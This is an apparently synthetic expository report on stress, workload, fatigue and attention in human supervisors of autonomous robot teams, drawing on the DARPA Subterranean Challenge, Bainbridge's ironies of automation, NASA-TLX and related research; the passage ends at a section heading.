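# Stress, preparation and attention in people who supervise autonomous machines

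## What a supervisor of autonomous machines does

In supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. The machine may be a chemical plant, an aircraft on autopilot, a team of robots or a software agent that does office work. This report uses "operator" and "supervisor" interchangeably for the person. Psychologists have studied how people cope with such jobs since the Second World War, and robotics teams have more recently added field records.

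One of those records comes from 23 September 2021. An operator from the Australian team CSIRO Data61 sat at a bench outside a course built in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, with 60 minutes to find objects hidden in tunnels, caves and mock city infrastructure. The team had two tracked vehicles, two four-legged robots and two small drones that rode on the tracked vehicles. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that a legged robot called Bingo ran ahead into the cave section, dropped out of radio contact and fell at 22 minutes. At about 28 minutes a tracked vehicle, Rat, lost a track while turning over a mine rail and stayed where it was. The operator didn't find out where Bingo had gone until around 30 minutes, when the other legged robot, Bluey, came back into range with some of Bingo's data. Bluey fell at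 about 40 minutes.

That left the second tracked vehicle, Bear, which could not fit through the low cave passage with a drone on its back. A moving obstacle had closed one way around it, and Rat was blocking the other. So the operator drove Bear to a small cavern, launched the drone there just to get rid of it, and went on through the cave, mostly by joystick. In the last minutes Bear got close enough to Bluey to collect its data, and the operator reported one more object with 25 seconds left. Over the same hour, the operator also had to check 203 reports of possible objects from the robots, 29 of which were real.

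### The operator's tasks

In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people work with automatic systems, described automation as shifting a job from active to supervisory control, a phrase that the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* also uses. After that shift, the operator's work consists of five tasks: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.

Most of the planning happens before the machines start. Data61 had decided that legged robots suited stairs and narrow passages, tracked vehicles suited rough caves, and drones needed high ceilings. The plan was for a legged robot to go in first and a tracked vehicle to follow, dropping radio relays along the way. Instructing then means turning the plan into commands the machine can carry out, such as sending Bluey to the urban section or telling Bear to leave a relay at a junction.

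The operator monitored the robots on two screens. One showed a map with each robot inside a coloured ring that indicated its radio link, its errors and how much of its data had yet to reach the base. The other listed the possible objects. Both screens went out of date quickly. Sean Humbert, who led the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE, told AFCEA that after the first turn in a tunnel the robots are "basically disconnected from the network", and the team no longer knows where they are or what they have found. The operator therefore has to guess why a robot is silent. During the final run, when Bluey and Bingo were both out of contact, little at the base station showed that Bluey had climbed a flight of stairs, explored a subway platform and come down the other side while Bingo lay on the cave floor.

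An intervention is anything the operator does to change what the system is doing, from setting a destination to taking the joystick. Learning means using the results in the next plan. In both of Data61's preliminary runs, the legged robot in the urban section fell on the same train tracks within about ten minutes. For the final run, the operator gave the area leading to the tracks a low priority, which prevented a third fall there.

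### From the joystick to full autonomy

How much effort an operator needs to intervene depends on the mode of control. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) name four modes for the Data61 system in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*.

In teleoperation a person drives the robot directly, usually while watching its video. This takes continuous attention, a steady radio link and enough skill to judge terrain through a camera, and one person can drive only one robot at a time. In 2020 a team called Coordinated Robotics built its whole strategy around that limit. Its operator drove a robot in until the video began to fail, backed it up into range, left it there as a radio relay and drove the next one past it.

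With waypoints, the operator marks a destination and the robot finds its own way there. The operator is free to do other things during the journey, but must return when the robot arrives or gets stuck, and must know the place well enough to choose a sensible destination. Operators could give Data61's drones waypoints at three levels of precision: an exact point in space, a point on the map with no set height, or a plane that the drone could reach anywhere along its surface. The plane let the operator send a drone in a general direction without knowing what was there.

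In directed autonomy, the operator assigns tasks or marks areas as priorities, and the robots choose their own actions. Each Data61 robot identified the places where mapped, passable ground met unexplored space, and the robots bid against one another for those places. Their bids depended mainly on travel distance. The operator could influence the bidding by drawing a box on the map, or by marking a junction to raise or lower the priority of everything beyond it. Kottege and colleagues found the junction method especially valuable because it works when nobody knows the shape of the area beyond the junction. The operator needs to judge where effort will pay off and predict how the robots will respond to a mark on the map, but no longer needs to drive well.

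Under full autonomy, the operator doesn't steer the robots as they explore, but still watches them and judges what they find, and must decide when to leave them alone.

Operators mix these modes freely. The figures below show the share of each ground robot's operating time spent in each mode during the final run. They combine some of the finer categories that Kottege and colleagues recorded.

| Mode | Rat (tracked) | Bear (tracked) | Bluey (legged) | Bingo (legged) |
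|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 12.5% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Waypoints, including relay drops | 17.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Directed autonomy | 4.1% | 15.4% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Full autonomy | 65.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 10.5% |

These are shares of the robots' time and are a poor guide to the operator's. A priority box that governed Bingo for most of its run might have taken seconds to draw, but every minute of driving Bear took a minute of the operator's full attention. This is why the number of machines one person can handle varies so much with the mode. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators often could not directly control more than one robot during complex tasks, but managed four to eight semi-autonomous ones better.

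Data61's operator worked mainly through waypoints in 2019, had no means of steering the robots' exploration in early 2020, and had a full set of tools for directing them by 2021. The team's history therefore doesn't fit a reading of the four modes as successive stages of progress. MARBLE also moved towards more human control. Its operator, Dan Riley, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2022) that the turning point came when the team gave the supervisor "more capability to take more control of the robots", a change it made on the last day.

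However, an operator can make things worse by taking over the wrong task. When Data61 tested its tracked vehicles in natural caves in 2020, several rolled over, mostly while an operator was using a joystick to force a vehicle into places it would not enter autonomously. The team concluded that on such ground the software drove better than a person with a delayed and partial view. Operators could still help decide where to explore next, because they could often recognize flaws in the robots' maps.

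### The rules of the Subterranean Challenge

Both teams were competing in the Subterranean Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2018 to 2021 to speed up work on robots for underground search and rescue. The challenge is a useful source on supervision because the organisers put one person on every team in the same position and scored the teams. DARPA held preparatory events in mine tunnels in August 2019 and in an unfinished nuclear power plant in February 2020, but cancelled a third, in caves, because of the pandemic. Its *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021) set the final for 21 to 24 September 2021. A parallel contest in simulation allowed no human input.

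Under DARPA's *Competition Rules* (2021), each team in the physical contest had a single Human Supervisor, who could not be replaced after a run began. A pit crew of up to four colleagues could prepare and repair robots at the entrance and talk freely with the supervisor. They could see battery levels and network status but not the maps or anything the robots had found, so they could offer advice but could not take over any of the reviewing. Roaten reports in *Subterranean Showdown* that MARBLE brought 16 people to the final, and only Riley could issue commands during the run.

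Each team had 30 minutes to set up. The two preliminary runs lasted 30 minutes each. The prize run lasted 60 minutes and alone decided the final ranking. DARPA did not forbid teleoperation but did not expect it to be viable, since radio links would fail underground. It also planned to change the course between runs so that memorising a route would help little.

Teams scored points only by reporting objects. The prize run had 40 objects of ten kinds, including backpacks, mobile phones, ropes, pockets of gas and mannequins that stood for survivors. A team earned one point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a position within 5 metres of the true one. The scoring computer responded within about a second. In a tie, the team that had scored its last object earlier finished ahead.

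DARPA also limited the number of reports to 45 for the 40 objects in the prize run and 25 for the 20 objects in the preliminary runs. Events before the final had allowed 40 reports for 20 objects. Wrong and duplicate reports counted toward the limit. If the Data61 operator had passed on everything the robots sent, at the run's average of 3.38 reports a minute, the operator would have reached the 45-report limit in a little over 13 minutes. At the run's overall ratio of true to false reports, those 45 would have included six or seven real objects.

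The supervisor therefore had to decide whether to submit each object the software reported. Rejecting a real object lost a point, and accepting a false one used up a report. Waiting for a robot to get closer and send a clearer picture might help the supervisor decide, but it took time, and the robot might not come back. Raising the software's threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the software would also have missed more real objects. Data61 kept the threshold low, had its robots filter out repeat sightings, and left the final judgement to the supervisor.

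The robots of 2021 are now a few generations old, but DARPA has kept the competition format. In its Triage Challenge, robots look for casualties at staged disasters and assess their injuries. The *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) schedule the final for November 2026.

### Timed missions and long watches

A run in the Subterranean Challenge ends at a fixed time, typically after 20 to 60 minutes, and unfinished work doesn't count. Something is always waiting for the operator, who spends much of the run choosing what to neglect. While the operator is driving Bear, for example, object reports pile up.

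A long watch puts nearly the opposite demand on people. During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that gave away German submarines. For most of a flight nothing appeared. The operator had no queue to clear and few choices to make, but had to stay ready for a faint signal that might come at any moment or never. The National Academies list air traffic control, work in nuclear power plants and the monitoring of patients' vital signs as civilian jobs with the same demand. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, extends the concern to people who monitor AI agents doing office work.

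Designers of both kinds of system tend to rely on the same safeguard, a human who will step in if something goes wrong. In Data61's run, the human did step in. With most of the robots lost, the operator had to work out a new route from a partial map, give up a working drone, and then drive through a narrow cave under time pressure. A person who panicked could not have done this, and a person new to the vehicles probably couldn't have either. This operator had learned each robot's limits mainly through weekly test sessions.

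Observers on the radar patrols had extensive training and strong reasons to care, but they missed more submarines as the watch went on. Researchers later named this decline the vigilance decrement. Skill and composure could not help an observer who had not noticed the submarine. Saying that "the human will step in" therefore assumes that the person will be calm, practised and attentive enough at the moment they are needed, even if that comes late in a frantic hour or several hours into a quiet night.

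### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation itself makes such a person harder to find. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with examples from aircraft cockpits. It defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

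The argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and wants them out of the system. The designer automates as much as possible, which is the regular and predictable part of the work. The person the designer did not trust is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may not form a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

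Data61's operator had roughly this kind of job, handling three tasks that software could not yet do safely. The first was dropping radio relays. The team had written software to do this automatically but did not use it in competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel. The second was identifying objects, because the object detector was unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. The third was inferring the source of gas and phone signals, because the robot could measure only their strength at its own position.

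Bainbridge divides the tasks that automation leaves to a plant's operators into two groups, monitoring and taking over. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they have to take unusual actions. They should therefore be more skilled and have a lighter workload than average, but their manual skill fades while the automation does the work. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who must suddenly take over from an automatic system don't have time for this, so they have to act on minimal information.

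Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looks. People cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so a plant needs an automatic alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct.

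If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

This argument applies almost completely to the long watch, but only partly to the timed mission. An operator who has been directing robots for 40 minutes is not idle and has up-to-date knowledge of most of what is going on. But the operator lacks current information about any robot that is out of contact. When one reappears after a long silence, the operator is briefly in the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator, who must act before having time to catch up.

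The problem persists with better automation, which makes the remaining cases rarer but no easier. Operators get daily practice at diagnosis when alarms are frequent, but hardly any when the plant almost never fails. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training their operators.

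## Stress, workload and fatigue: what they are and how they are measured

Two operators can face the same stalled robot with ten minutes left, and only one may feel stress. The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman gave the standard explanation in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984). They define stress as the state that arises when a person judges that demands tax or exceed the means of meeting them, rather than as the event itself or the body's reaction to it.

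That judgement has two parts. In what Lazarus and Folkman called primary appraisal, people judge whether anything is at stake. If they think so, they may see harm already done, a threat of harm to come, or a challenge with something to gain. In secondary appraisal, they judge whether they can handle it. Despite the names, the second part matters as much as the first and need not come after it. An operator who has freed the same vehicle from the same kind of rail a dozen times sees a nuisance, while a newcomer who knows that the vehicle is carrying unsent data sees a threat and has no idea what to do about it. People revise these judgements as things change, so the newcomer's stress may vanish when the vehicle starts moving again.

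Explaining stress by appraisal becomes circular if a researcher concludes that an operator felt threatened only because the operator looked stressed. Researchers therefore have to measure appraisal separately, usually with a few questions before and after the task. They may still miss judgements that people make too quickly to notice.

### Workload, arousal and frustration

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes it as the burden that meeting the mission's requirements places on the operator. Workload and stress don't always rise together. An experienced operator can enjoy a busy run despite a heavy workload, while someone waiting to hear from a silent robot may be very stressed with almost no work to do.

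Arousal is how activated the brain and body are, on a range from drowsy to highly alert. Fear raises it, but so do excitement, coffee and climbing stairs. Frustration is the feeling of being blocked from a goal. It doesn't require a threat or a lack of ability, and it can be strongest when people know exactly what they would do but aren't allowed to do it.

Robinson and colleagues recorded a case that separates these states. In half of their 12 controlled missions, the operator could not steer the robots once they had started exploring, but still had to check the objects the robots reported. One operator found watching "less stressful" than operating but "more frustrating". The appraisal account explains this fairly well. The ban on steering removed decisions the operator could get wrong, so less was at stake, but the operator still wanted to help a robot that was going the wrong way. Operators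 also rated their workload lower. Arousal might have risen or fallen, since irritation can raise it just as worry can.

### Active, passive and sleep-related fatigue

Fatigue is a loss of the capacity or willingness to keep going. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) classifies fatigue by cause, using drivers of partly automated cars as its main example.

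Active fatigue comes from sustained high mental demand. An operator who has spent most of an hour driving a tracked vehicle through a cave by joystick is likely to have it. Passive fatigue comes from monotony. When people have little to do, their arousal drops and their attention drifts. Chong and Baldwin cite a simulator experiment in which people monitored a car that controlled its own speed and steering. Their pupils shrank steadily, a sign of falling arousal. By the end they reported more mind-wandering, and their responses to occasional sounds tended to get slower. Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep, long hours awake and the time of day, so an operator can have it before the shift begins.

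Active, passive and sleep-related fatigue can all slow a person's responses, but they call for different remedies. Reducing an operator's workload relieves active fatigue but may worsen passive fatigue, and neither a lighter nor a more interesting task makes up for lost sleep. Someone watching a quiet console at four in the morning probably has both passive and sleep-related fatigue, and a slow reaction time doesn't show how much each contributes.

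It is less clear what active fatigue uses up. Psychologists usually say "cognitive resources", but Chong and Baldwin point out that decades of research have not produced an agreed definition of the term. A literal fuel seems unlikely, because the brain's total energy use is almost the same during a task as at rest, and local blood flow differs by 5% or less. Chong and Baldwin suggest that connections between neurons strengthen with use during waking hours, and that the accumulated load impairs performance until sleep reduces it. If they are right, active and sleep-related fatigue share part of their mechanism and are less distinct than their names imply.

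Chong and Baldwin also define fatigue as "an adaptive state of stress", which uses "stress" more broadly than Lazarus and Folkman do. A person who is pleasantly exhausted after finishing a long job is fatigued but has nothing at stake, so they aren't stressed in Lazarus and Folkman's sense.

### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The most common way to measure workload is with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) describes how it was developed from ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to supervisory control and simulated flight. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

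The full procedure has two parts. After the task, the operator marks each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which the researcher converts to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so a high number there means the operator felt unsuccessful.

The operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15, the sum of the weights. For an invented operator after a timed mission, the calculation might look like this:

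| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 350 | 15 | 1,110 |

The weighted score is 1,110 / 15 = 74. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the plain average, called the raw TLX, which here is 350 / 6 = 58.3. The gap of nearly 16 points comes mostly from physical demand. This operator sat at a desk, and physical demand was not a source of workload, so the weighting removes its low rating, while the plain average gives it a sixth of the weight.

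The weights also adjust the score to each operator's view of what causes workload. Suppose a second operator gave the same six ratings but thought that performance and frustration were the main sources of load, with weights of 3, 0, 1, 5, 2 and 4 in the order of the table. That operator's score would be 910 / 15 = 60.7. NASA's developers intended this, because people mean different things by "workload". But no scale can be chosen in more than five of the 15 comparisons, so even an operator who felt nothing but time pressure could give it at most a third of the total weight. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) explains that the weights are for cases where researchers do not assume that the six scales matter about equally.

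In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) used the questionnaire to measure the workload of filling it in. Seven people completed the full version after a chart-reading task. Their ratings averaged 51.8 without weights and 65.3 with them. Ten others completed the short version, which has only the ratings, and averaged 50. Comparing the first group's weighted score with the second group's unweighted score would therefore wrongly suggest that the first group had a much harder task. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the short one, and people rated it more frustrating (70 against 40 on the frustration scale). These figures are rough because there were so few volunteers, but weighting can change a score whatever the sample size.

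Researchers have not settled whether the raw or the weighted version of NASA-TLX is better at detecting real differences between tasks. Hart reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed NASA-TLX, 29 of which compared the two versions. Some found the raw score more sensitive, some found it less sensitive, and some found no difference, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Either version works within one study, but a raw score from one study is not comparable with a weighted score from another.

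Hart also warned that nobody had established a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. People rate a task partly against what came just before it, so a score of 74 may mean something different after easy runs than after hard ones.

A further problem with using NASA-TLX to measure stress is that it combines stress and frustration in one item. An earlier version had nine scales, including separate ones for stress and fatigue. According to NASA's manual, the developers found fatigue irrelevant to workload, and stress redundant with frustration. The frustration item in the current version, as reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), therefore covers feeling "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed". An operator who is less stressed but more frustrated has to express both changes with one mark. This may do little harm to an estimate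 of workload, but researchers can't tell from the frustration score which of the two feelings changed.

### The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire

Gerald Matthews and colleagues developed the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire in the 1990s to describe how people feel while performing a task. They found that the moods, motives and thoughts people report tend to fall into three groups.

Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration. Distress combines tension, unhappy mood and a lack of confidence or control. Worry is mostly cognitive and combines dwelling on oneself, self-doubt and distracting thoughts about the task or other matters. Distress is the closest of the three to stress in Lazarus and Folkman's sense, because it includes feeling unable to cope.

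People fill in the questionnaire before and after the task, and the researcher calculates the change on each scale. To make changes on the three scales comparable, researchers usually divide each change by the standard deviation of scores in a comparison group. If an operator's engagement falls from 20 to 14 and the standard deviation is 6, the standardized change is −1.

Unlike a single stress score, separate scores for distress and engagement can distinguish between operators who could both call their shift stressful. An operator with too many robots to handle might become more distressed while staying fully engaged, whereas one with nothing to do might mainly lose engagement.

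The questionnaire still depends on people knowing how they feel and being willing to say so, and an operator who fears losing the job may not be willing. It also measures stress at only two points in time. Three very stressful minutes in an otherwise calm mission may barely affect the answers given at the end, and an operator who was already nervous at the first questionnaire will show a smaller rise at the second.

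### Signals from the body

Physiological measurements avoid some of these problems because a sensor can record during the task without the operator having to answer questions. But the sensor only records activity in the heart, skin or glands, and someone still has to work out what caused it.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between neighbouring intervals. If four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 40. Their squares average about 2,567, which gives an RMSSD of about 51 milliseconds. Real measurements use minutes of data. The parasympathetic nervous system, which controls the body at rest, produces much of this variation, so RMSSD often falls when a person is under strain. But RMSSD also changes with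 breathing and posture, and varies widely with age and fitness.

Heart rate variability does not track attention in a simple way. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) had 32 volunteers watch a simulated pressure gauge for 30 minutes, take a break of nearly six minutes, and then watch for ten minutes more. Performance did not steadily rise or fall with variability, and the relation differed from person to person. A control room that set one alarm threshold for all its operators would therefore misjudge some of them.

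Skin conductance is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin, usually measured on the fingers or palm. It rises when the sweat glands become active, within a few seconds of a surprise. These glands respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, so skin conductance is a fairly direct sign of arousal and useful for pinpointing when something happened. It doesn't distinguish alarm at a falling robot from delight at finding a survivor. Heat and hand movements also disturb the measurement, which is a problem when the operator is holding a joystick.

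Cortisol is a hormone that the adrenal glands release in response to stress, among other things. Researchers usually measure it in saliva, where it peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins. A sample taken at the end of a 30-minute run therefore mostly reflects the run's opening minutes. Cortisol also rises sharply after waking and declines through the day, so a morning run would look more stressful than an afternoon run, even if both were equally stressful, unless the comparison allowed for the time of day.

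Such signals are hard to interpret even with good equipment, as one field study shows. In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) measured 38 working air traffic controllers before and after a shift, using a sports watch and a three-minute reaction test. Average heart rate fell from 83.8 to 80.9 beats a minute, and the watch's own "stress" score fell from 45.0 to 39.5. Heart-rate variability rose from 41.2 to 46.7 milliseconds, a change just short of statistical significance. Reactions slowed from 379 to 401 milliseconds, but results varied so much between people that this could easily have been chance.

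The watch's readings suggest that controllers were less stressed at the end of the shift than at the start. Their stress may have fallen, but they may also have been losing alertness on a monotonous shift, getting used to the measurements, following the body's daily rhythm, or relaxing because it was time to go home. Aich and colleagues list all of these explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. The watch took a reading of about two minutes at each end of the shift, so there is no record of what happened in between. The stress score comes from the manufacturer's unpublished formula and rose and fell almost perfectly with heart rate (a correlation of 0.96), so it is not separate evidence.

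The researchers also combined five signals from the watch into a single index of strain and tried it on 13 trainees in a simulator, where it detected a change over a session more reliably than the reaction test did. Trainees with a higher index also tended to react more slowly and feel sleepier, but among the working controllers the index had no clear relation to reaction time. Yet Aich and colleagues suggest that a falling index over a quiet shift may accompany a decline in attention, so a supervisor who saw only the index would not know whether to worry about a rise or a fall.

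Aich and colleagues distinguish momentary arousal from strain, which they define as the accumulated burden of regulating arousal over a shift. Two controllers can have the same heart rate at five o'clock even if one has worked much harder to stay composed. Although the index has "strain" in its name, it measures only momentary arousal.

### The inverted U

A simple rule connecting stress with performance would make these measurements easier to use. The best-known candidate is an upside-down U, in which performance is poor when arousal is low, best at some middle level, and poor again when arousal is high. Textbooks often call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, after *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908).

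Yerkes and Dodson studied how mice learn. Each of 40 mice had to choose between a white box and a black one, and got an electric shock if it started to enter the black one. Each mouse had ten tries every morning until it had chosen correctly for three days in a row. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock, and made the task easier or harder by changing the difference in brightness between the boxes.

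At medium difficulty, the mice learned fastest with a moderate shock of about 300 units, needing 80 tries on average. With a weak shock, only one mouse in four had learned after 20 days. When the boxes were very hard to tell apart, a weaker shock of 195 units worked best. When they were easy to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with the strongest shock in that set, 420 units, so there was no inverted U. Yerkes and Dodson assumed that learning would slow at some higher level, but they did not test this because they did not want to injure the animals.

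The experiment therefore tested how the strength of a punishment affects the speed of learning. Nobody measured arousal, and the mice were not performing a skill they already had. The hardest level had only two mice for each strength of shock, and the medium level used only three strengths, so the true best value might lie between them. Teigen (1994) traces the law's history in *Yerkes-Dodson* and notes that it originally concerned stimulus strength and habit formation. Later versions replaced the shock with "arousal" or "stress" and learning with "performance", and often left out the difficulty of the task, which was the most interesting part of the result.

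The curve may still be roughly right for some purposes. Chong and Baldwin describe a similar shape in research on the locus coeruleus, a small area of the brainstem that helps to regulate arousal. The brain responds more distinctly to signals that matter for the task when background activity there is moderate. If activity is too low or too high, relevant and irrelevant signals become harder to tell apart and people are easier to distract.

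Without a way to locate the peak beforehand, the inverted U cannot predict whether pressure will help or harm an operator's performance. It can explain either result afterward, since a decline can be attributed to arousal past the peak and an improvement to arousal short of it. The curve also treats arousal as one quantity, although a person can be tired and tense at the same time.

### Adaptation to too little and too much

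Peter Hancock and Joel Warm proposed a different model in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention* (1989). It describes how people adapt to demands, from too little to too much, and what happens when adaptation breaks down. They argued that the task itself, and not only the heat, noise or danger around it, can be the main source of stress.

The middle of the range is a comfort zone, where people meet the demands without having to try very hard to adapt. Farther from the middle in either direction, people first become uncomfortable. They then have to use mental capacity to adapt, which lets them keep performing well for a while. Beyond a certain point, attention fails and performance drops steeply. At still greater extremes, the body can no longer maintain a stable state, as in heatstroke. A graph of performance is therefore level across a wide middle section and falls sharply on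 both sides.

On the inverted U, performance falls with each step away from the best level. On the plateau, an operator can become uncomfortable and then badly strained while performance hardly changes, until a small extra demand makes it collapse. For example, an operator might manage a fifth robot under normal conditions but not when the radio is also failing. The plateau model also puts very busy and very quiet periods at opposite ends of the same scale, which helps explain why some operators find both stressful.

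The model's main weakness is its horizontal axis. Hancock and Warm described demand in terms of how fast information arrives and how well it is organised for the person receiving it, but it isn't obvious how to score a robot mission on either. Engineers would like to know in advance how much demand will make an operator's performance drop sharply, and the model doesn't provide a number. It is also debatable whether a quiet watch belongs at the "too little" end, since staying ready takes work even when the screen may show very little.

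### Protecting the main task

Robert Hockey, a British psychologist, looked more closely at what people do while they are still on the plateau. His paper *Compensatory Control in the Regulation of Human Performance under Stress and High Workload* (1997) starts from the observation that people under stress often perform much better than theories of stress predict.

According to Hockey, people compare their performance with their goals and correct the difference. Small corrections are routine and take no noticeable effort. If the gap persists, a person can either try harder, up to some limit, or settle for less by working more slowly or accepting more errors. Trying harder protects the result but brings tension, bodily activation and later fatigue. Hockey argued that most people protect whatever they regard as the main task and save effort elsewhere.

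He described four ways the hidden effects can appear. People neglect side tasks. They switch to simpler methods that need less memory and planning. They show signs of strain, such as anxiety or raised stress hormones. After the work, they prefer shortcuts on the next task. An operator of a robot team might let object reports wait, stop coordinating the robots and handle them one at a time, feel tense throughout, and then skip half of the checks before the next run.

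In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, operators seemed to neglect a side task when they could steer the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new object report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not steer. Teams with a steering operator also found more objects during the same missions. This fits Hockey's account but doesn't confirm it, because the steering operators also had more to do, and nobody had told them to review reports as fast as possible.

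Like the inverted U, this theory cannot be disproved by performance alone, because steady performance can mean that a person is compensating and falling performance can mean that the person has lowered the goal. A proper test needs an independent measure of effort, which has all the difficulties of questionnaires and sensors. Researchers also have to know which task the person is protecting. This was fairly clear in the Subterranean Challenge, which gave points only for objects, but an operator in a power plant may have several duties and no official ranking of them.

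Even so, because operators can compensate in this way, an unchanged score is not good evidence that they are coping comfortably. Hart makes a similar point about workload ratings, which sometimes rise while performance stays the same, because good results on a difficult task can put an unacceptable strain on the operator. Suppose two operators each report 14 objects in half an hour, but one has time to spare while the other ignores every battery warning and stops planning ahead after the first ten minutes. If a robot falls in the next run, the second operator has much less capacity left to deal with it. To detect this difference beforehand, a team would need to time a side task such as answering battery warnings, ask for ratings of effort after each run, and give both operators a new problem once the run is over.

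## Stress during timed missions

Few researchers have recorded both how operators felt and how well they did in timed missions with real robots. To measure both, Robinson and colleagues counted the objects found in each run, timed how long the operators took to deal with reports, asked for workload ratings and interviewed the operators afterwards. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and was published in 2025. It used the kinds of robots that Data61 took to the Subterranean Challenge.

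The researchers first reviewed four 60-minute runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, where Data61 staged its own version of the cancelled cave event. The operators used the joystick for only 8.65 minutes in total, or 3.6% of the four hours. Each run scored four points. Of the 16 objects found, the ground robots detected 14, and the operator spotted the other two by inspecting the map. The researchers then designed a controlled experiment to find out what human steering contributed when there was so little of it.

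### Twelve missions with and without steering

The experiment ran over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Each mission lasted 30 minutes, with 16 objects to find. Most missions used two tracked vehicles and a legged robot, and Missions 3 and 4 added a second legged robot. The two operators knew the system very well, having each led about 50 runs and assisted in about 50 more. They worked from a hut in the middle of the course, while a safety observer followed each robot on foot, ready to press an emergency stop.

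Staff changed the course every day with fencing, barriers and barrels. Each operator had one session a day of two missions, on the same course with the objects in the same places. In the first mission, the operator could steer the robots in any way. In the second, the operator sent them off and could then only watch and accept or reject the objects they reported. The operator could not correct a wrong label or position, even when the error was obvious from the picture.

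| Course | Missions | Operator | Found with steering | Found without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 and 12 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | | 90 | 79 |

The preprint reports totals of 90 of 96 objects found with steering and 81 without. But its mission tables show that two of the 81, both in Mission 8, came too late, which leaves 79 found on time. One robot detected a rope at 29:29, but the operator didn't submit it until 31:15. Another robot detected a helmet after the 30 minutes were over.

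Seven of the 11 objects that separate the two totals come from Missions 5 and 6. In Mission 6, the robots detected six objects in the first 12 and a half minutes and only one more, at 25 minutes. They had trouble with a narrow gap beside a chair, and a safety observer stopped one vehicle after its tracks caught in temporary fencing. The operator said afterwards that driving briefly by joystick or setting a couple of waypoints would probably have got a robot through the gap.

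This is a good reason to let a person help a stuck robot, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In Mission 8, the same software found 14 objects on the same course, also without steering. The two unsteered runs differed by as much as the steered and unsteered runs in the pair with the largest gap. The steered run did better in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. If steering made no difference, three untied pairs would still all favor the same condition one time in four.

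Steering didn't reliably save time. On the first course, the robots had detected 15 objects by 18:30 when the first operator steered. Without steering, they took until 27:17 to detect as many. On the third course, the unsteered robots detected all 16 objects by 25:34, nearly four minutes sooner than when the second operator steered. The steered teams covered about 11% more ground in total. Their safety observers dealt with two serious incidents, compared with three for the unsteered teams, but a difference of one incident is too small to mean much.

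### Higher workload and slower answers

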